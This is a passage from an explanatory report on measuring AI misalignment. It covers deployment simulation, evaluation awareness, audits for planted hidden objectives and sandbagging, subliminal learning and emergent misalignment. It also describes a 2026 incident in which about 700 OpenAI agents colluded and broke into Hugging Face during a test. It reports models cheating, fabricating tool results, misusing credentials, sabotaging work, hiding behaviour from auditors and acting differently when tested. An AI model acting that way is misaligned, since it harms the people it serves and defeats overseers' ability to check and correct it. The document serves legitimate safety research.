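| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |

Over all 20 categories, d adds up to +64.6, so the simulation did slightly worse than the naive forecast. The common misbehaviours largely determine this total. The simulation correctly predicted that the model would misreport or invent the results of its tools about three times as often as before. It lost the resulting advantage over the naive forecast on fabricated facts, which it predicted would fall by half. Extremism rose fivefold but hardly affected the total.

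To see whether chance could explain the result, Williams and colleagues reversed the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination. In 66% of the combinations, the simulation did at least as well as it actually had (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that the simulation was better overall than repeating the old rates.

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, and the naive forecast is hard to beat when little changes. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs warning of large changes, which the naive forecast can never give.

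Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered a new set, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. OpenAI's summary correctly calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but only the March set came entirely before the release, and it did not significantly beat either the naive forecast (p = 0.64) or the hard prompts (p = 0.13).

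Williams and colleagues also found two mistakes after seeing the results and, to their credit, published them. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With the wrong number, the simulation was ahead of the naive forecast, though not significantly. The correction put it behind, which shows that an overall verdict on the method can depend on a single number. The other mistake had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. With both corrected, the simulation still estimated rates better than the hard prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers warn against treating this as confirmation of the original hypothesis.

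### Calculator hacking

With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment (behaviour the developer does not intend) that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT during the period. When they later ran the automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it detected calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have used the audit to find the problem in time. However, detecting one fairly common misbehaviour is weak evidence of how many others the audit would catch.

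Calculator hacking also produced the largest error in the forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast was for the rate to fall sharply from GPT-5.2's level, but it tripled.

Two things could have gone wrong. GPT-5.4's users might have asked for different things from GPT-5.2's users, or the simulation might have failed to reproduce the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own release. Let r(5.4→5.2) be its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) its simulated rate on its own, and r(5.4) its real rate. Then:

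r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right reflects the change in conversations, because the model and the software are the same in both runs. The second reflects the simulation's lack of realism, because the conversations come from the same release. The two factors can partly cancel each other.

If the simulation had been perfectly faithful, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5 times. Changes in the conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the calculator hacking error, which leaves at least a factor of 8 for the simulation itself. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking is a misuse of the browser, so it seems especially likely to change when the browser does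 not work quite as it does in ChatGPT.

This is fairly encouraging for the method, since engineers can make a simulation more faithful but cannot control what users ask. But the models in the study were closely related, and their users asked for similar things. If a new model can do something that earlier models could not, the old conversations will contain few requests for it. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after such a change.

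Rates also changed between releases, partly because OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the model. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Using only the most recent conversations would probably improve the forecasts.

### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in every 10 million conversations. The chance that a simulation of one million conversations includes at least one such failure is:

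1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would occur about ten times a day after release, at 100 million conversations a day. By the rule of three, OpenAI would have to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

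The limit is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has listed, because an audit may overlook a single strange reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new type that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types. They found none in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, which under these assumptions rules out new types more common than about one in 35,000. A new type slightly rarer than that could still produce more than 2,500 bad replies a day at the same volume of traffic.

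A developer can look for rare failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. If one conversation in a thousand concerned poisons and all the failures in the example occurred in those conversations, their failure rate would be one in 10,000, and sampling 30,000 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But this works only if someone already suspects where the failures are. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as an addition to hard prompts and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

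### Simulated tools

A chat reply is fairly easy to simulate because the conversation contains nearly everything the model needs. An agent such as Codex may open files, run commands and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task, and each result can depend on the last. OpenAI often cannot reconstruct all of these interactions. It also cannot give an unreleased model free access to live systems, because the model might cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

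Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some network services. To test realism, they showed a judge (a version of GPT-5.4) a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

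OpenAI used about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had worked with Codex. In simulations of GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the model misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. OpenAI also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper does not compare this forecast with what GPT-5.5 did. The realism test shows only that GPT-5.4 could not tell simulated sessions from real ones, and a stronger model might be able to.

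### Evaluation awareness

That weakness matters because a model that recognises a test (evaluation awareness) may act differently in it, although it does not always do so. In a 2025 study, nine leading models read 1,000 transcripts and judged which came from tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect accuracy gives 1. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests.

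In one of three measures of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it to identify the tests. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of its judgements. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out ChatGPT or wanting help with schoolwork.

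The other two measures are based on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Metagaming, which is any reasoning about oversight or grading, appeared in 62% to 76% of cases in alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the results for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. For chat, replaying real conversations therefore seems to remove most of the clues that the model is being tested.

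Measures based on written reasoning may underestimate how often models recognise tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examines models that adjust their behaviour in a test without mentioning that they have noticed the test. A monitor that reads their output would miss this. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

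Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. In its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The objection is fair because readers can't correct the audit's results without knowing whether awareness made the model behave better or worse.

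Many researchers expect models to behave better when they notice a test, much as Volkswagen's diesels emitted less during emissions tests. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they induced that awareness. If this pattern were general, the rate of misbehaviour in a test would be a lower limit on the rate in real use.

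### The study of respected warnings

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. They studied agents that encounter a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. An agent succeeds if it makes the safe decision, such as respecting the warning. They compared six models' success on a test of this with their success in comparable situations from real Codex use.

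All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on the study, gives the differences as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that someone was evaluating them, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

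Those last figures are far higher than the 0.018% for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat, but they are not directly comparable because the studies covered different models and kinds of work. Still, a warning in the middle of a task is the kind of thing a tester might plant, so an agent that encounters a real one has some reason to suspect a test.

The models' success depended less on whether they noticed the test than on what they thought it was for. According to Infobae, they succeeded in 46.1% of all attempts. They succeeded in 61.3% when they correctly reasoned that the aim was to respect warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was to resist prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page or a file. A model that expects such an attack may treat a genuine warning as a trick and ignore it, which would explain the low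 figure.

This comparison alone could mislead, because the attempts in which a model guessed wrongly may also have been the harder ones. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment, varying what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct aim raised its success substantially, and telling it a wrong aim lowered it. The experiment shows that a model's belief about a test's aim can change the result, but not how much such beliefs contribute to the gap between the test and real use.

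Some of the gap may be due to differences between the test cases and the real ones. Infobae reports that Hsu and Arnesen described their matching of the two as approximate and said that six models are too few for firm conclusions. If the real warnings were clearer or easier to obey than those in the test, the models would have done better in real use even if they had never suspected they were being tested. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* distinguishes this kind of mismatch from evaluation awareness. A model may take a test for real work and still behave differently later because the test left out some feature of the real job.

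Other experiments support the idea that the supposed aim of a test affects how a model behaves. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* measured how often Qwen3-32B, a freely available Chinese model, complied with requests in a set of safety tests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described it as a test of its boundaries. Noticing a test may therefore make a model either more or less willing to do something harmful.

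*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that a newer model looked better when the prompt began by saying that its task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. On a programming task with a tempting shortcut, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without that sentence and 7% with it. The sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on one artificial task, and calls it very tentative.

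These results make it hard to correct a test score for evaluation awareness. If a model respected 50% of warnings in the OpenAI test, it would respect about 60% in real use with the smallest gap that Hsu and Arnesen found, and about 87% with the largest. A different test might need a correction in the other direction. Some faults appear only on tasks that a model expects someone to grade, so a test can also provoke misbehaviour that ordinary users would never see.

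### OpenAI's position in December 2026

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, accepts that evaluation awareness can make a test overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use. It argues that the warnings test is still useful because models that scored better on it tended to do better in real use. This is a reasonable defence of using the test to rank models, though it rests on only six models. A developer cannot tell from a ranking how often the best model will ignore a warning.

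OpenAI now combines three kinds of evidence. It uses fixed tests to track known faults from one model to the next. It observes models during training, in internal use and in production, and deployment simulation is part of this work. It also gives other AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Such a search can find failures too rare to appear in a million ordinary conversations, but it does not estimate how often users will encounter them.

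OpenAI also says that models may realise they are being tested in deployment simulation, as they may in its fixed tests. Even when a task comes from real use, a model can infer that the environment is artificial if one simulated tool lists a file that another cannot find. Newer models are better at spotting such inconsistencies, so a simulation that was realistic enough for GPT-5.4 may not be for its successors. OpenAI therefore has to keep checking its forecasts against real use.

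Real failures can also improve the tests. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. It reports that progress on those tests led to safer behaviour in production.

### Outsiders' access to usage data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that makes the models. OpenAI chose the 20 categories, wrote the grading instructions, used one of its own models as the grader and decided which conversations to include. It registered its forecasts publicly and reported results that did not favour the method, which is reassuring, but outsiders cannot repeat the work. The insurers' institute could count Waymo's crashes from reports that a regulator required, while nobody outside OpenAI has a comparable count of ChatGPT's bad replies.

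In a post that accompanied the simulation study, OpenAI acknowledged that laboratories usually cannot share real conversations with academics or independent researchers, who therefore lack the most informative evidence. The reason is mostly privacy. Anthropic has said that companies do much of the research on evaluating alignment internally and publish it late or not at all, which can leave blind spots.

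Williams and colleagues tested whether public data could replace OpenAI's own data in forecasting how often models misbehave. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. The researchers had three GPT-5-series models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations and graded the replies. The WildChat forecasts missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

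Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either, and the graders used that reasoning to detect deception. Without the reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Public conversations thus seem good enough for a rough estimate of how often a chatbot misbehaves. WildChat might work less well for other companies' models, since all its conversations were with OpenAI's models. It also contains no long tasks with tools, so a study like the one on warnings could not have used it.

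An outsider who makes a forecast from WildChat also cannot check it. Williams and colleagues could calculate the 2.44-fold error only because they had the real rates. An independent auditor could write the grading instructions and have OpenAI run them on its logs. This would let the auditor choose the categories instead of OpenAI, without exposing anyone's conversations, but the auditor would still have to trust OpenAI's account of which conversations it had sampled.

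## An audit for a planted objective, with and without training data

An auditor who can read a model's training data and inspect its weights should learn more than one who can only send it prompts. This is hard to confirm on an ordinary model, because nobody knows which faults it has. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this problem by planting a fault in one of Anthropic's models and asking four teams of researchers to look for it.

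### The planted objective

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so if the reward model has a bias, such as scoring long answers higher, the chatbot can acquire it too. Marks and colleagues gave their chatbot the objective of exploiting such biases, even when that is worse for the user.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the same model and describe its training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, but others could do harm, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The researchers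 then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. The model also acted on the five they had held back as a check, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

Chocolate in a recipe would alarm few users. Someone grading ordinary conversations might record every odd reply and still miss their common cause. Knowing that cause matters because it would help the grader predict replies that nobody has seen yet.

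### Four teams with different access

The teams had three days and knew nothing about the objective or the model's training. Three teams could examine the weights and search the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only black-box access and did not find it.

Four teams are too few to show much. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the black-box team still had a one in four chance of being that team. Three successes in three attempts are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 37%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. One failure in one attempt is compatible with almost any rate. The teams may also have differed in skill, and none could repeat the audit once it knew the answer.

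The black-box team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure does not show which of them it needed.

### Automated auditors

AI agents can repeat the game many times, because each run starts with no memory of the last. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a post by Anthropic researchers, reports that an agent with tools for chatting with the model, interpreting its internal activity and searching its training data found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fix on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had also used this game to develop it.

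The post credits both the interpretability tools and the training-data search. The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often label. But it also depended on the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on text without them. The tool may therefore have worked largely as an elaborate way to search the data.

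The researchers' own method needs no training data from the audited model. It trains two copies of that model together. One turns a snapshot of internal activity into an English description, and the other tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's internal activity, and found references to known biases of reward models. The descriptions can contain false details, so the researchers trusted recurring themes more. The method shows that an auditor can sometimes do without the training data, but the agents still needed the model's weights, so it doesn't show that black-box access is enough.

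Giving agents more data did not always help either. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents did better than agents that could also search the data from later training. The agents with both assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly looked there, but the documents about the Oxford study were in the first-stage data.

### Audits of many planted behaviours

An audit of a single planted objective is little evidence about audits in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and uniformly positive feedback for Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not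 to confess. An AI agent then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool needed no access to the weights. A helper model wrote the openings of many texts, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools for examining or altering internal activity did worse than the best tool. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they did not have and the agent pursued these false leads.

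No agent in AuditBench could search the training data, so this result conflicts less with that of the four-team game than it seems to. The study compares prompting with inspecting the weights, and prompting sometimes succeeded by drawing traces of the training data out of the model. Text completion revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but it barely helped with the most resistant models trained on conversations. Another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation. One model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to discover that the model favoured such users.

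Ordinary chat was enough to expose behaviours that appear in many replies, such as flattery, but it did badly on those that appear only when a particular subject comes up. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when someone discussed specific legislation, and the agent with chat alone identified this in 1 of 16 runs. Evidence from generic tasks has the same limitation. Anthropic gave a similar reason for testing OpenAI's models in simulated high-stakes situations instead of ordinary use. It said such tests are likely to catch behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary testing with real users.

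The share of faulty models that an audit detects also depends on how the models were trained. In AuditBench, the success rate averaged over all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although the groups had the same planted behaviours and differed only in training. Because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, AuditBench does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

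*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) did include innocent models. In the study, led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), auditors had to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities in tests (sandbagging). After up to 160 person-hours, they had classified one model correctly. They accused all three innocent models and missed one of the two that were sandbagging. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

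The opposing team set out to fool the auditors and gave the innocent models odd habits that looked suspicious. The result therefore applies more to a dishonest developer than to faults that arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues also say they tested too few models to estimate a detection rate.

Training data can help auditors when prompting fails. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits missed a model's planted loyalty to a politician unless the auditors knew whom the model favoured. They also found that screening the training data picked out harmful examples.

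### Subliminal learning

Screening training data works only if the harmful examples look harmful. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a language model can acquire a trait from data that would look normal to an inspector, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loves cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but properly formatted numbers, and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then answered "cat" more often than before. They found that the preference transferred only if teacher and student shared a base model. This condition is not unusual, because developers often train new models on the output of related ones.

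Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models and found the effect fragile. They trained student models on 10,000 number lists, usually repeated each experiment with six sets of lists, and asked 50 questions 100 times each. In one version, the teacher model had a preference for wolves. A small Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and as high as 50.4% after, but the result depended heavily on the training method.

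The method was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to modify a model. Instead of changing a large matrix of weights W₀ directly, LoRA leaves it fixed and learns a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has only r columns and A only r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, a correction of rank r = 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32 and weaker at lower and higher ranks. Across the animals tested, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They found no transfer for dolphins, and none at all in Llama 3.1.

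The title's claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA seems fair for these open models. It is less certain for OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, mattered even more. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves. Each row uses the rank at which the effect was strongest when the training and test prompts matched.

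| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9 | 13.0 | 97.9 |
| None | 1.6 | 19.9 | 18.0 |

The middle row shows why relying on behaviour alone is risky. The same model mentioned wolves in nearly every answer under one prompt and in fewer than one in a hundred under another. An auditor who happened to use the Qwen prompt would have found that the model mentioned wolves less often than before training.

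An inspector who read all 10,000 lists would have found only numbers, but a record of where the lists came from would have shown that a model instructed to love wolves wrote them. For this kind of fault, the useful part of a training file is the record of where the data came from, and screening the content can't replace it.

### Emergent misalignment

Sometimes an inspector can see that training data are bad without being able to predict their effect. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Their fine-tuned version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original model never did.

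*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that study, notes that GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model showed the strongest effects. It also describes two controls that did not cause the problem, one using secure code and the other using insecure code that the user had requested to teach or learn about security.

A scan for security flaws would have flagged the insecure code in both the harmful data and the educational control, but only the harmful data changed the model's behaviour broadly. No theory had predicted this difference. A behavioural test would have missed the change if it had covered only programming, the obvious subject to check after training on code.

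Developers have since found ways to suppress emergent misalignment, such as mixing in harmless data or further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), a newsletter, these methods work on the standard test, but the misalignment returns when a prompt resembles the original training context. Someone who knows the training data can write such prompts, whereas a black-box auditor would have to find them by chance.

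Behaviour can also lead investigators to faults in the data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. To find out why, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's internal activity, which suggested that it was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led them to training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

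### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence contributes. Let π be the prior, the probability that a model is misaligned before the audit. Let c be the audit's catch rate, and f the rate at which it accuses models that are sound. After a clean result, the probability that the model is misaligned is:

P(misaligned | clean) = π(1 − c) / [π(1 − c) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose the prior probability that a model is misaligned is 5%, and the audit catches 60% of misaligned models without any false alarms. Of 1,000 such models, 50 are misaligned, and the audit misses 20 of them. It also clears the 950 sound ones, so 20 of the 970 models with a clean result are misaligned, or 2.1%. If knowledge of the training had lowered the prior to 1%, only 0.4% of models with a clean result would be misaligned. To reach 0.4% from a 5% prior by auditing alone, the audit would have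 to catch about 92% of misaligned models.

The table gives the probability that remains after a clean audit, again without false alarms.

| Catch rate | Prior of 5% | Prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Knowledge of the training can also raise the prior probability of a planted objective. If an inspector finds insecure code in the data and raises the prior from 5% to 20%, a clean result from an audit with a 60% catch rate lowers the probability to 9.1%, which is still above the original 5%.

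To justify lowering the prior to 1%, someone would have to show that models with similar training records have rarely turned out to be misaligned, and no developer has a long track record of that kind. Subliminal learning makes the reduction harder to justify when the training record lists the content of the data but not its origin.

The calculation also assumes that the catch rate is the same for models whose training looks clean. That rate may be too high, because a fault that leaves no visible trace in the data may also be hard to detect in behaviour. If the audit caught only 30% of those models, the 1% prior would fall to 0.7% instead of 0.4%. Two independent audits that each caught 60% would together reduce a 5% prior to 0.8%, but a second run of the same audit is likely to miss much of what the first one missed.

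False alarms hardly change the meaning of a clean result, but they greatly weaken an accusation. If a model has a 5% prior chance of being misaligned, and the audit catches 60% of misaligned models and falsely accuses 10% of the others, then a clean result lowers that chance to 2.3%, while an accusation raises it to only 24%. A developer would therefore need further evidence before acting on an accusation.

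### How well anyone knows the catch rate

In 2026 Alexa Pan, an AI safety researcher, argued that the catch rate of current audits is poorly established. If she is right, the 60% in the calculation is little more than an assumption, and a clean audit could be strong evidence against a planted objective or almost no evidence at all.

The published figures support her. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With so few behaviours, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If the prior probability of a planted objective is 5%, a clean result would lower it to 3.3% at a 35% catch rate, or to 0.4% at a 93% catch rate. A person also had to review the many conversations that the agent flagged.

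A larger sample of planted faults would narrow that range, but real faults may differ from planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely, because narrow training leaves traces. The sandbagging models, by contrast, may be harder to catch than any whose faults arise by accident, and nobody knows which group the next misaligned model will resemble more.

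Anthropic researchers tested their company's own auditing in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two versions without that training and ran a light form of the company's usual audit on all five. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models, without knowing which had been trained to sabotage.

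He identified every one correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the company's audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage it. This conclusion is reasonable but limited, because they did not train the saboteurs to hide.

The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and nearly always noted it in its summaries of single conversations, but the incidents were not apparent in the overall report or the average scores. Waymo's school bus violations were likewise not apparent in its crash statistics. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. All five models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and the agent would have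 caught all three saboteurs by itself if the innocent versions had behaved as well as a released model.

One saboteur may also have shown subliminal learning. The researchers generated its training examples with a hidden instruction to sabotage Anthropic, then removed the instruction and any reasoning that mentioned it. When they gave the trained model the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," it still continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. An inspector who searched the final training data for that stated intention might not have found it.

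Outside tests offer limited reassurance. UK AISI found no sabotage of research by three Anthropic models, but said that its method might miss a model that acts only when it is confident of success. Tests could also catch less sabotage if models recognise that they are being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tools and code. Its tests became harder to distinguish from real use, with the average score on their realism measure rising from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, so the artificiality of the earlier tests does not seem to have distorted the result much in this case.

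Developers could estimate the catch rate better by running more blind tests like the one at Anthropic. Three catches in three attempts support a rate of at least 37%. An audit would need six in six to support the 60% used in the calculation, and 29 in 29 to support 90%. These figures apply only to faults similar to the planted ones, so the tests would have to include models that conceal what they do and models with faults that nobody planted.

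## Faulty training tasks and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. Nobody had deliberately introduced the fault that led to the break-in, so investigators had to work back from what the agents did to possible causes in the test and in the training.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its products have, to find out what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company had not intended to release.

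*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, which they recognised was outside their task. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

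Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Part of the difference may be that an agent that solves its task stops working and has less time to find the other agents. But Wijk and colleagues report that many of the agents had impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not intended.

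OpenAI also searched the records of a training run that contributed to the research model. It found that elaborate cheating had become more common during the run and that the training had then reinforced it. For example, one agent was supposed to recreate a software package but obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased.

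OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed" to what happened in July. The caution is justified, because a trend within one run does not show how the model would have behaved if the cheating had not been reinforced. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question either, since their six days at OpenAI did not cover the earlier incidents in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

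### How a bad task rewards cheating

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a reward model or an ordinary program, such as a set of tests that the model's code must pass. A program takes little compute to run, but it checks only what its author thought to check. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the author did not intend.

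*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests have been altered to contradict the instructions. For instance, the instructions might specify a list in ascending order while the test accepts only descending order. A model can pass such a task only by cheating or by writing code that treats the test as a special case.

A simple model shows why these tasks matter in training. Let q be the probability that the model cheats on a task, R_c the average reward for cheating and R_h the average reward for honest work. If the algorithm adjusts only the log-odds of cheating, ln(q/(1 − q)), it pushes them up or down in proportion to:

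q(1 − q)(R_c − R_h)

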